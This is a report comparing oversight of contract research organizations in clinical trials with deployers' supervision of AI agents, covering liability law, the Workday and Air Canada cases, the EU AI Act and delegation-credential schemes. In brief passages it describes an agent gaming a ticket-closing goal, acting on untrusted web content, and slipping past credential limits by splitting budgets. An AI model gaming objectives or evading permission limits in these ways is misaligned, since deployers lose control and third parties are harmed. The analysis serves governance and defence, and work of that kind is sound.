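# Oversight of Outsourced Clinical Research and Its Lessons for Supervising AI Agents

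## Sponsors, contract research organizations and AI agents

A clinical trial tests a drug or other treatment on people under a written plan. The company that wants to sell the drug usually starts the trial and pays for it, but others do much of the work. Doctors at hospitals treat the participants, and hired firms may choose the hospitals, check the records and analyze the data. Regulators have therefore had to decide how a company can take responsibility for work that it did not do and mostly did not see. Over about forty years, they have developed a system of written agreements, checks before hiring, monitoring, audits, inspections and penalties.

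Organizations that use AI agents face a similar difficulty. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions with limited human direction, and the people who give it a task rarely watch every step. Few authors have directly asked whether the drug industry's arrangements would help here, so most of the answer has to come from comparing the two, beginning with who does what in a trial.

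### One trial, from protocol to submission

*Investigational New Drug Application*, a set of US regulations in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules), defines a sponsor as the party that takes responsibility for a clinical investigation and initiates it. A sponsor can be a drug company, a university, a public agency or an individual. Unless one individual fills both roles, the sponsor "does not actually conduct the investigation", so being a sponsor involves some delegation. Even when a company runs a trial with its own staff, the company is legally the sponsor and the staff are the investigators.

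Suppose a company has tested a new blood-pressure drug on perhaps 20 to 80 people (phase 1) and then on up to several hundred patients (phase 2). It now plans a phase 3 trial, with several hundred to several thousand participants, to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks. The trial's plan, called the protocol, sets out who may take part, what dose they get, what the doctors will measure and how they will limit the danger to participants.

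The company can write the protocol itself or hire a contract research organization (CRO), an independent contractor that takes on one or more of a sponsor's duties. *Strengthening clinical development activities and preparedness for vaccine manufacturers from emerging countries*, a 2022 survey of about 26 firms, found that 12 of 25 firms always wrote their own protocols and only two never did. Half the firms always outsourced data management and statistics. Of 25 firms, 21 outsourced monitoring at least sometimes, so many sponsors also hire contractors to check the work. The sample is small and covers only vaccine manufacturers from emerging countries, so the general pattern matters more than the exact shares.

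Two outside bodies review the plan before anyone takes the drug. One is the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The sponsor sends it an application with the protocol, the animal results and the manufacturing details, and names any CRO that has taken over duties. Under the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987), the trial can start 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold", an instruction not to begin or continue the trial.

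The other body is an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States. It reviews the protocol, consent forms, recruitment advertisements and any payments to participants, and nobody may enroll until it approves. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators agree on common standards for medicines, publishes the international standard for running trials, known as good clinical practice (GCP). Its *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026) recommends that the committee have at least five members, including one from outside medical science and one independent of the hospital. Only members independent of both the sponsor and the investigator should vote.

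The investigator is the clinician who conducts the trial with participants at a hospital or clinic, known as the site. Each investigator must sign a commitment to personally conduct or supervise the work, obtain participants' consent, look after them, keep their case histories and report serious medical events to the sponsor immediately. Investigators can also hire help, so ICH uses a broader term than CRO, "service provider", for anyone a sponsor or investigator engages to do trial work.

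During the trial, monitors from the sponsor or the CRO check that participants consented and met the entry criteria, and compare reported data with the original records. They may not take part in the clinical work at the site they monitor. The sponsor reviews the safety evidence as it arrives. If it concludes that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must stop the affected investigations within five working days under US rules.

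When the trial ends, statisticians analyze the data and the sponsor submits the results to the regulator with its request to market the drug. Inspectors may then examine records at the site, the sponsor or the CRO. A sponsor that outsourced everything it could may reach this point without any of its employees having met a participant.

### How contractors entered the rules

The FDA proposed rules on the duties of sponsors and monitors in September 1977 but never completed them. It revived the provisions on CROs in its 1987 rule, explaining that the use of such firms had "grown increasingly common". The rule let sponsors transfer duties to a CRO in writing, which made the CRO answerable to the regulator for them. ICH adopted its GCP guideline, known as E6, in May 1996. *Current practice and perspectives in CRO oversight*, a 2017 survey of German drug companies, describes a later shift from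 outsourcing single tasks to handing whole studies, including quality management, to one contractor. ICH's first major revision of E6, in November 2016, put more weight on how sponsors oversee their contractors. The FDA issued it in March 2018 as *E6(R2) Good Clinical Practice*. The third revision, E6(R3), followed on 6 January 2025. It took effect in the European Union that July, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*, and the FDA (2025) published it as guidance in September. In the United Kingdom its principles, though not the whole guideline, became law on 28 April 2026, according to the government's *Clinical trials for medicines*. In June 2026 ICH adopted Annex 2, which covers matters such as remote data collection and data from routine care, and issued a consolidated text. The annex takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027.

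### What the delegating party cannot see

The sponsor faces what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal hands decisions to an agent, which in this older sense means any person or firm that acts for another. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) traces the difficulty to incentives combined with unequal information. Before hiring, the principal cannot fully judge what the agent is able to do. Afterwards, a court or regulator may be unable to verify what happened, even when both sides can observe it.

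In a trial, for example, a nurse records a patient's blood pressure and the sponsor sees only a number in a database, which may look just as good if the nurse guessed. A monitor who visits the site learns more than the sponsor but less than the nurse, and the sponsor then reads the monitor's report, so information can be lost at each step. Sometimes the sponsor lacks more basic knowledge. In MHRA's *Sponsor oversight part 1* (2018), British inspectors listed gaps in sponsors' contracts with vendors among the main issues they found in this area, and asked whether the sponsor even knew of every vendor on the trial.

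Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the costs of delegation into three parts in 1976, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their scheme to AI. The principal pays for monitoring, and the agent pays for bonding, which is whatever it spends to show that it can be trusted. The third part is the residual loss, the harm from decisions that still differ from what the principal would have chosen. In a trial, site visits are monitoring, and a CRO's own quality system works as a kind of bonding.

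In a clinical trial, unlike an ordinary contract, much of the residual loss falls on people who never signed the agreement. Careless treatment can harm participants, and later patients can take a drug that bad data made look safe. The sponsor also loses if its application fails, but a sponsor that counted only its own losses would probably pay for less checking than participants and patients would want. This is a good reason for a regulator to set requirements that the contracting parties might not choose themselves.

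*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* assumes that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so the classical worry about a shirking or self-serving contractor does not apply. Two problems remain. The first is that nobody can specify an objective completely, so an agent told to resolve customer tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The second is that an agent acts on material its principal never sees, such as a web page the principal would have distrusted. These problems can remain even if agents do have interests, since *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* argues that conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for the alignment problem to arise. The first problem can also occur with human contractors. For example, a hospital under pressure to recruit could enroll patients who do not qualify.

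AI agents also affect outsiders. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, yet those people were rarely notified or given a way to challenge the agent's actions. The person who needs a remedy is often not the one who gave permission. Trial participants are better protected because they give consent, an independent committee reviews the risks on their behalf, and the consent papers tell them whom to contact about an injury. Future patients have no such role and depend on the regulator. Someone whose loan or job application goes through an AI agent may be closer to the position of a future patient, but often has no regulator checking the work.

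### AI agents in 2026

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and found two main ways of thinking about agents, one based on the autonomous pursuit of goals and the other on acting for a principal. They also quote Singapore's January 2026 framework, apparently the first government framework written specifically for agents. It acknowledges the lack of consensus and instead lists common features: some independent planning, and action over several steps toward a goal set by a user.

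Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent can take actions. In Raji and Bashir's example, a text-generating system can propose a travel itinerary, while an agent can also book the trip and make sure that it does not clash with other appointments. They list uses in finance, health care, customer service and software engineering. Agents have also begun to work in clinical trials. According to KPMG figures that Raji and Bashir cite, the share of organizations deploying agents rose from about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third.

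Agents can also delegate. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes systems in which one agent divides a task among other agents and combines their outputs, for instance by a vote. The delegating agent receives the outputs but may lack information about how the others produced them. Subcontracting in clinical trials is a close parallel, and ICH expects a sponsor to oversee important work that its contractor subcontracts.

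Three kinds of organization are involved with an AI agent. The developer trains the model the agent runs on. The vendor, which may also be the developer, sells the agent as a product or service. The deployer uses the agent and gives it tasks and permissions.

### Earlier comparisons with drug regulation

People who look to medicine for lessons about AI have mostly studied drug approval. The AI Now Institute, a US research organization, drew three broad lessons from the FDA. Regulators should judge both whether a product works and whether it is safe. They should make companies produce and disclose information. They also benefit when others, such as doctors and insurers, provide a second check. AI Now acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because a drug trial measures success against an agreed end point, whereas makers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims specific enough to test.

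None of these lessons concerns how a company supervises a contractor. Approval deals with a product, and the organization that deploys an agent could still give it a badly written task or far too much access, even if the agent passed every test before sale. Approval also depends on supervision more than the comparison suggests, because the FDA's judgment of a drug is only as good as the trial data, and contractors may have collected, checked and analyzed most of that data.

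### Who takes whose place

The deployer is the natural counterpart of the sponsor because it starts the work, decides what the agent may do and expects to gain from the result. Its grant of data access and tools serves some of the same purposes as a trial's protocol and list of transferred duties, although a protocol is a long document and an agent's instructions may be a single line. ICH expects sponsors to have access to a contractor's procedures and performance figures, but a small company that rents an agent from one of the largest technology firms may lack the bargaining power to ask for the equivalent.

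The CRO's counterpart is harder to identify because there are two candidates, the agent and its vendor or developer. The agent does the work and makes the mistakes, so any test of competence or check on results has to cover it. But it cannot sign an agreement or pay damages. The vendor or developer can do both and can usually change the product when something goes wrong, but it does not carry out the deployer's particular task and may know little about it. A CRO fills both roles, because the firm that signs the contract also employs and directs the people who do the work.

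The deployer, not the vendor, usually gives an AI agent its daily instructions, which makes it hard to treat the vendor as the CRO and the agent as the CRO's employee. The agent may be more like a worker whom one firm supplies and another directs. Trials also have such workers, and ICH makes the investigator who uses them responsible for ensuring that they are qualified and properly informed. Raji and Bashir likewise list the difficulty of determining an agent's principal among the problems of governing it.

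Proposals for AI liability divide responsibility in a similar way. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic study of agents that act on online platforms, would assign each risk to whoever can best prevent or control it. The provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's authorized scope and for missing logs, the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for overriding required warnings, and the platform for negligent security. The study's model does not establish a single correct rule. Under this division, the account holder would be responsible for much less than a sponsor is.

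Two parties to a trial, the investigator and the independent review committee, have no obvious counterpart in the supervision of AI agents. An investigator has duties to the participants that the sponsor cannot waive, while an employee who approves an agent's actions works for the deployer. AI Now makes the related point that doctors' obligation to act in their patients' interest has few equivalents in AI. An independent committee reviews a trial before it starts, but an agent's assignment normally gets no such review.

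Later sections compare the CRO with both the AI agent and its vendor, because an oversight method that suits one may be useless for the other. A deployer cannot negotiate a contract with an agent, and inspecting the vendor's offices may reveal little about what the agent did in a customer's accounts.

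## Who answers for delegated work

When a contractor makes a mistake in a clinical trial, the regulator has to decide whether to act against the contractor, the sponsor or both. American and European law differ on this, and many large trials fall under both.

### Transferring a duty and keeping it

Section 312.52 of the US rules in the eCFR now governs the written transfer of duties that the FDA introduced in 1987. A sponsor can transfer any or all of its obligations to a CRO, and it keeps any duty that the document leaves out. One general sentence is enough to transfer them all. Under section 312.52(b), a CRO that fails in a duty it has assumed faces "the same regulatory action as a sponsor". Wherever the regulations mention the sponsor, they also apply to the CRO, to the extent of the duties it has taken on.

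Section 312.52 leaves open how much responsibility remains with a sponsor after a transfer. The FDA told sponsors in its 2013 guidance on monitoring that they must still oversee a CRO's work, although the word "transfer" suggests that little responsibility remains with them. Some of the agency's measures also affect the sponsor regardless of who was at fault. A clinical hold stops the sponsor's trial, and if the FDA distrusts the data, it may refuse to approve the sponsor's drug.

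Section 3.6.6 of the international guideline, ICH E6(R3), also allows a sponsor to hand over any or all of its trial activities, but the sponsor keeps "ultimate responsibility" for them, including protecting participants and making sure that the data are reliable. The contractor should run its own quality management and tell the sponsor about incidents that might affect safety or results. Similarly, if a sponsor finds a firm to do part of an investigator's job, such as visiting participants at home, the investigator remains responsible for that part.

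Article 71 of Regulation 536/2014, the EU's law on clinical trials, lets a sponsor delegate any or all of its tasks by written contract. Delegation does not reduce the sponsor's responsibility, in particular for participants' safety and the reliability of the data. An American sponsor, by contrast, can transfer its legal obligations along with the tasks.

A company that runs one trial in both regions can comply with both systems at once. ICH allows transfers only "in accordance with applicable regulatory requirements", so section 3.6.6 leaves room for the US rule. In the United States, the regulation makes the CRO legally answerable, while the FDA's version of E6(R3), which is nonbinding guidance, recommends that sponsors regard themselves as ultimately responsible. In the EU, a sponsor cannot use its US transfer document as a defence. A sponsor with no office in the EU generally also needs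 a legal representative there, who must ensure that the sponsor meets its obligations. The simplest course is probably to supervise the CRO everywhere as closely as EU law requires, and to treat the US transfer as giving the FDA a second party to pursue.

### A safety report that arrives late

Suppose the blood-pressure trial has sites in Ohio and Spain, and the sponsor has hired a CRO to receive reports of medical events and forward them to regulators. A participant in Ohio develops life-threatening liver failure. The investigator tells the CRO the same day. A physician at the CRO concludes that the drug probably caused the liver failure and that this was unexpected given the drug's safety documents.

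US rules give the sponsor seven calendar days to report an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days for other serious unexpected reactions. The EU regulation sets the same limits and also covers reactions at the trial's sites outside Europe. If someone at the contract research organization misfiles a case and regulators hear of it after three weeks, both deadlines will have passed.

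In the United States, the FDA can act against the CRO for the late report as if the CRO were the sponsor. It might begin with a warning letter, and in a serious case it could go to court, since federal law prohibits failing to make a required safety report. The sponsor would still answer for the duties it had kept, such as reviewing the safety evidence as it came in. Who answers for the late report depends on the wording of the agreement. If the CRO had agreed only to collect the reports, and the sponsor had kept the duty to submit them, the FDA's case would be against the sponsor, even though the CRO caused the delay.

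In Spain, the late report is the sponsor's failure whatever the agreement contains, because EU law places the reporting duty on the sponsor and Article 71 does not change that. Each member state sets its own penalties, so fines vary by country. The national authority can also suspend the trial or revoke its authorization. The EU regulation has no equivalent of section 312.52(b), so the consequences for the CRO depend on national law and on its contract, under which the sponsor may be able to claim damages.

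Participants in Spain went on taking the drug during those three weeks, and the sponsor was the party with the power to stop the trial. Penalizing the sponsor for a report it did not know was due may seem harsh, but keeping it responsible gives it a reason to find out what its contractor knows.

### An agent in the contractor's place

Suppose an AI agent does the CRO's job. It reads the incoming reports and decides which ones to send. It classifies the liver failure as an expected reaction, so it sends no report.

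The sponsor cannot transfer its duty to the agent, because section 312.3 of the US rules requires a CRO to be a "person", which American drug law defines as an individual, partnership, corporation or association. There is also a practical reason. The threat of a fine or a public warning can make a firm more careful, but an agent has no money or reputation to lose. The FDA could insist that the company switch the agent off, but that would be a measure against the company.

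A vendor could take the CRO's place if it agreed in writing to assume the reporting duty. A sponsor that only rents the agent and runs it itself keeps the duty. Many vendors would probably refuse to assume it. *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that customers may ask vendors to promise that their agents comply with the law, while vendors may prefer to divide obligations by who controls the training data, the deployment or the end use. A developer that supplies only the underlying model is even less likely to accept the duty, since it may not know that anyone is using the model for safety reports.

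The US model faces a more basic difficulty outside medicine, because it requires specific duties to transfer and a regulator to enforce them. US drug rules give sponsors a long list of such duties, and sponsors can transfer each of them to someone else by contract. A company that uses an AI agent to answer customers or book deliveries has few such duties to transfer.

Retained responsibility is easier to apply to AI agents. The deployer is responsible for the task no matter who or what does it, so nobody has to settle the agent's legal status or get the vendor's consent. A sponsor that ran the agent itself would answer for the missing report to both the FDA and the European authorities. If a CRO ran the agent after taking over the duty, the CRO would answer to the FDA and the sponsor to the European authorities, just as if an employee had misfiled the case.

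### Agency law and software

In common-law countries, agency law generally binds a principal to what its agent does within the authority the principal has given. It also generally makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, excludes computer programs from the legal definition of an agent and treats them as instruments of their users. On this view, users bear the consequences even of unforeseen malfunctions.

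Several legal scholars, including some whose work Raji and Bashir review, have asked whether agency law should apply to AI. Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) proposes treating an AI system much like an employee, so that the people behind it would be liable for the harm it does without proof that they were careless. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law mainly to identify problems, such as unequal information and doubtful loyalty. Kolt argues that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not work well on agents that act very fast, in great numbers and for reasons that are hard to interpret. If so, deployers may have difficulty fulfilling the responsibility they retain, even if it is easy to write into law.

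*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that an authorized delegate needs no entitlement of its own because it exercises the principal's, and therefore that websites should normally admit agents acting for users who have access themselves. The same reasoning seems to support the view that deployers remain responsible for delegated work, since a deployer that claims the agent's access as its own can hardly disown what the agent does with it. The deployer's permission may not be enough, however. Pattison and colleagues see the beginnings of a legal standard requiring authorization from both the user and the platform in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity.

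### What courts have decided

An early case concerned a chatbot that could only give information. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It wrongly replied that customers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The decision is a clear example of retained responsibility, although it does not bind other courts and did not address the chatbot's supplier.

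*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the US federal court in San Francisco, concerns the supplier's liability. Workday sells software that employers use to process and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that the discrimination laws did not apply to it because it was only a software vendor.

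Those laws cover employers and also "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Workday could be such an agent if Mobley's allegations were true. She found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes between delegating the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward to software and delegating it to a person. The ruling does not cover every software company. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

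Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose, since Mobley had not alleged facts that showed intent. The claims that went forward allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

In June 2026 Lin took the reasoning a step further under California law. The lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday had argued that its liability must depend on that of its customers. Lin disagreed and held that an agent answers directly for its own part in the regulated activity. This rule resembles section 312.52(b), under which the contractor also answers for itself. But a CRO becomes answerable by accepting a duty in writing, while a vendor in Workday's position can become answerable simply because of what its software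 does. Under the older cases that Lin cites, employers also remain liable for discrimination when they delegate hiring.

No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 the court conditionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over, a step with a low legal bar, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), an account of the filings by the news site Bot Mutiny. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

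Workday's filings show how hard it may be to prove such a claim. The company argues that no evidence shows its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It adds that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people who got the job had little reason to join the lawsuit, so their absence from both groups does not show whether the feature changed anyone's chances.

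### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties in advance between the deployer and the "provider". A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, so the term covers most of the companies this report calls vendors. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document and test it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance and keep its logs for at least six months.

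Like the rules for clinical trials, the Act sets deadlines for reporting safety problems. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities, and the provider must normally report it within 15 days of learning about it. Each is liable for its own failure to report, and authorities can fine either of them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A contract between them cannot relieve either of its legal duties, which makes the Act stricter in this respect than the US rules on CROs.

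A deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The last possibility matters for AI agents because many are general-purpose. An employer that used an ordinary office agent to rank job applicants could take on the full duties of a provider for a model it did not build.

Most of this is not yet in force. The Act became law in August 2024, and its rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. Until then, a rejected applicant in Europe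 has to rely mainly on older laws on discrimination and data protection.

### Can a deployer fairly be held responsible?

Deployers have a serious objection. They cannot see why a model behaves as it does, usually cannot retrain it, and the vendor may change it while they are using it. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) warns employers that the product they configured may not be the one running now. For instance, Workday bought the maker of some of the disputed tools after Mobley sued.

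The customer may not be able to see the vendor's tests. In May 2026 the court ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests of one screening tool confidential, because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. The court also refused to make Workday hand over applicant data, which belong to the employers and are stored in accounts that Workday may not freely open. Each employer therefore has only its own applicants' data, and a rejected applicant has neither that data nor the test results.

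The usual reply is that sponsors also answer for specialist work. A small drug company may have nobody who could repeat a laboratory analysis or write the statistical code, yet ICH holds it responsible for the reliability of the results. It has to use qualified people, have medical experts available and fit its oversight to the risks of the trial. If it cannot supervise a task, it can choose not to delegate it. Deployers similarly decide what the agent works on, what it may access and whether anyone reviews its output. A contract can give them more control. Morgan Lewis describes clauses that let a customer suspend an agent immediately, even if the vendor disagrees.

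This reply is convincing for choices that a deployer makes itself. The court in *Mobley* made a similar distinction. Strydom explains that the collective action leaves out applicants whom an employer screened only on its own criteria, because in those cases Workday's software was no different from a spreadsheet.

The reply is much weaker for hidden defects in the model. ICH expects a sponsor's contracts to allow monitoring, audits and direct access to original records, and a CRO's statistician can explain an analysis and run it again. Few deployers can demand as much from a vendor, and even full access to a model might not explain a particular decision. There is still a good argument for making the deployer compensate the victim, since it chose to use the agent and profits from it, and an injured person should not have to work out which company was at fault. But making the deployer pay does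 little to get the defect fixed, because the deployer cannot fix it.

The best argument for shared liability comes from an example that Lin put to Workday's lawyers. In it, a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know. Workday's counsel accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. The US District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that if the vendor is not liable either, nobody is.

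Economic incentives support the same conclusion. In the *Delegation Rights* model, a vendor gains only part of the benefit of making its agents safer, because some of the harm would fall on other people, so it spends too little on safety. Making deployers pay for all the harm would correct this only if they could pass the cost back to the vendor, and few have the bargaining power to do that. Making vendors pay for all of it would give deployers less reason to be careful about what they let an agent do.

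Shared liability also has a drawback, because each side can blame the other. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that it "made none of the decisions" and that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court could judge its role only job by job. If the court accepts this argument, someone in Mobley's position might have to prove more than 100 separate cases.

Under an ICH rule for trials with several sponsors, all the sponsors have any responsibility that their agreement does not assign to one of them. A similar rule for AI agents would help by letting an injured person claim from the deployer or the vendor, and leaving the two companies to divide the cost according to who controlled whatever went wrong. European law is moving partway in this direction. Under a directive that covers products sold after 9 December 2026, makers of software, including AI, are liable for defects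 that cause death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, even if they were not careless. The directive does not cover discrimination, so it would not help a job applicant whom a defective agent had rejected.

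## Putting the division of duties in writing

Whether the FDA can act against a CRO for a missed duty depends on what the sponsor and the CRO wrote down beforehand. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is usually a set of permissions, which serves only part of the same purpose.

### The transfer document

When a sponsor transfers only some of its obligations to a CRO, section 312.52(a) of the US rules in the eCFR requires a written description of each one transferred. The sponsor keeps the rest, because any obligation not described "shall be deemed not to have been transferred".

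The sponsor also reports the transfer to the FDA on the cover sheet of its application. It gives the CRO's name and address, identifies the study, and either lists the transferred obligations or states that it has transferred them all. On the same form, it names the people responsible for monitoring the trial and reviewing safety information. The agency therefore knows from the start whom to approach about each duty. The FDA's 1987 rule already contained this reporting requirement in its present wording.

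Suppose the sponsor of the blood-pressure trial writes that the CRO will choose the sites, monitor them and submit safety reports to the FDA. US rules also require a sponsor to keep every investigator informed of newly discovered adverse effects. The agreement doesn't mention this duty, so it stays with the sponsor, even if its managers assumed that a firm handling safety reports would also warn the doctors. This default rule makes the sponsor responsible for a missing warning, but it doesn't ensure that anyone sends one.

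Section 3.6.4 of the ICH guideline E6(R3) has a similar default. A sponsor keeps each activity unless the sponsor specifically transfers it and a service provider accepts it. Because the transfer must be specific, a detailed list is probably safer than a general statement, although the US rule allows either.

ICH also says that sponsors should allocate roles before trial activities begin and, under section 3.6.1, document each agreement before the work it covers. This applies to agreements with investigators, service providers and bodies such as a data monitoring committee, an independent group that reviews a trial's results as they accumulate. Under section 3.6.3, contractors should agree to follow the protocol, GCP and the law, use the agreed procedures for recording data, keep essential records and allow audits and inspections.

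Section 3.6.2 calls for updating the agreement when the transferred activities change significantly. If a CRO starts with site monitoring and takes over the safety database six months later, the original agreement still leaves the database with the sponsor. The two companies need to amend it to match what their staff are doing.

Under section 3.6.11, if a trial has several sponsors, such as a drug company and a university, they should document who is responsible for what. They share responsibility for any duty they don't assign.

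### How gaps arise between contractors

A company can have a duty without knowing it, and this becomes more likely as the number of contractors grows. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) warned in a guidance document that splitting work among niche subcontractors could make it unclear who was responsible and who reported to whom, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Use of subcontractors a strain on GCP compliance, EMA says* (2012).

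MHRA Inspectorate's *Sponsor Oversight* (2018) reports that British inspectors often found contracts that omitted the reporting of urgent safety measures, which are immediate steps to protect participants, and of serious breaches of the trial's rules. A sponsor has seven days to report a serious breach, counted from when anyone working on its behalf, including a vendor, identifies the problem. If a laboratory takes five days to tell the CRO, and the CRO tells the sponsor at once, the sponsor has two days left. The inspectors also say that every agreed action needs a named person and a due date, and cite a trial in which nobody corrected a packaging problem and a participant took a fatal overdose of the trial drug.

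In December 2022 the EMA published updated guidance on how sponsors can show that they oversee delegated work, as reported in Cooley's *The EMA publishes updated guidance on sponsor oversight of delegated tasks* (2023). According to Clinical Pathways' *Updated EMA GCP FAQ guidance CRO oversight*, the suggested evidence includes detailed contracts and work orders and regular document review. GMP Compliance's *How can Sponsors Demonstrate Oversight for Delegated Activities?* also lists records of departures from the contract, explicit terms on subcontracting, and a documented evaluation of how the provider manages its subcontractors.

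Even a complete list can divide the work badly. Cooley's *GCP QA clarifies sponsor role in trial related tasks provides other updates* (2023) describes EMA advice to keep conflicting tasks apart so that, for example, a service provider doesn't check the quality of its own work.

Section 3.6.9 of the ICH guideline extends the sponsor's oversight to important subcontracted work but does not specify how close that oversight must be. The previous revision had similar wording, and a reader asked the MHRA Inspectorate whether sponsors had to supervise a subcontractor as closely as the CRO itself. An inspector replied that this depends on the risk. The sponsor should know about every subcontractor and agree to its use, often through a three-party agreement. The sponsor may then leave daily oversight to the CRO, provided that the CRO has sound methods and a clear way of escalating problems.

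### Permissions for AI agents

Software companies already have a common standard for delegating access, OAuth, which lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing a password. The application receives a token, a piece of data that it sends with its requests. The token has a scope, such as permission to read a calendar but not change it, and usually an expiry time.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, a study from Huawei, argue that OAuth suits agents poorly because a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, and because an agent that passes work to another agent needs several nested tokens. They distinguish six types of delegation, one of which is unconditional. The others limit the agent to certain actions or resources, to certain conditions (such as being inside the company's network), to a number of further handovers, to a period of time, or to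 cases that several people have approved. A contract with a CRO could include a version of nearly all of these.

When agents create or hire other agents, most recent proposals rely on the rule that each delegation grant (DG) in a chain can contain only permissions that the grant before it contained. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) writes this as scope(DGᵢ₊₁) ⊆ scope(DGᵢ). *Agent Authenticator* (2026) applies the rule to an agent's permitted actions, the services it may deal with and its expiry time. An agent may subdelegate only if its own mandate allows it.

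### A credential scheme in detail

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a working version of such a scheme, the Agent Identity Protocol. Many agents reach outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The paper cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that use this standard, which found that none checked who was calling.

The scheme uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Each credential is a chain of signed blocks. An agent can add a block to the chain but can't alter earlier ones.

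In Prakash's example, a person asks an agent to research a topic:

1. The person's system signs the first block. The agent may search and send email, spend up to 500 cents and allow at most three delegations. The credential expires after 30 minutes.
2. The agent passes the search to a specialist agent and signs a second block. This one permits searching only, with a limit of 100 cents, and gives a reason: "research query: climate policy trends".
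3. The specialist sends the whole chain to a search server. The server looks up the public key of the person's system and verifies every signature. It then checks that the chain permits a search, that the budget is valid, that there are no more than three delegations and that the credential has not expired.
4. The specialist can add a final block with its cost, 3 cents, and a digital fingerprint of the result.

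If the specialist tried to send an email, the check would fail. An agent can also create a short-lived helper by generating a new key for it and signing a block with narrower permissions. The block typically expires within minutes.

The scheme adds little overhead. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and in a test with two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the scheme took about 2.4 milliseconds of the total 2.7 seconds. Prakash also made 600 attempts to defeat it, 100 of each of six kinds, including forged credentials, expired ones and excessive delegation, and the scheme blocked them all. Ordinary signed tokens blocked 400, missing the excessive delegations and those that gave no reason. But the tests covered only attacks that the scheme was designed to stop, and the rule about reasons rejects only an empty field, so a false or meaningless reason would pass.

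The spending limit applies to each credential separately, so it doesn't cap the total. The agent in the example could give ten specialists 100 cents each, for a total of 1,000 cents, and every credential would pass. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents. *Provable Authority* (2026) instead proposes reserving each amount against an overall limit before issuing a single-use credential. It also proposes looking up an agent's authority in the same company record that governs human delegates.

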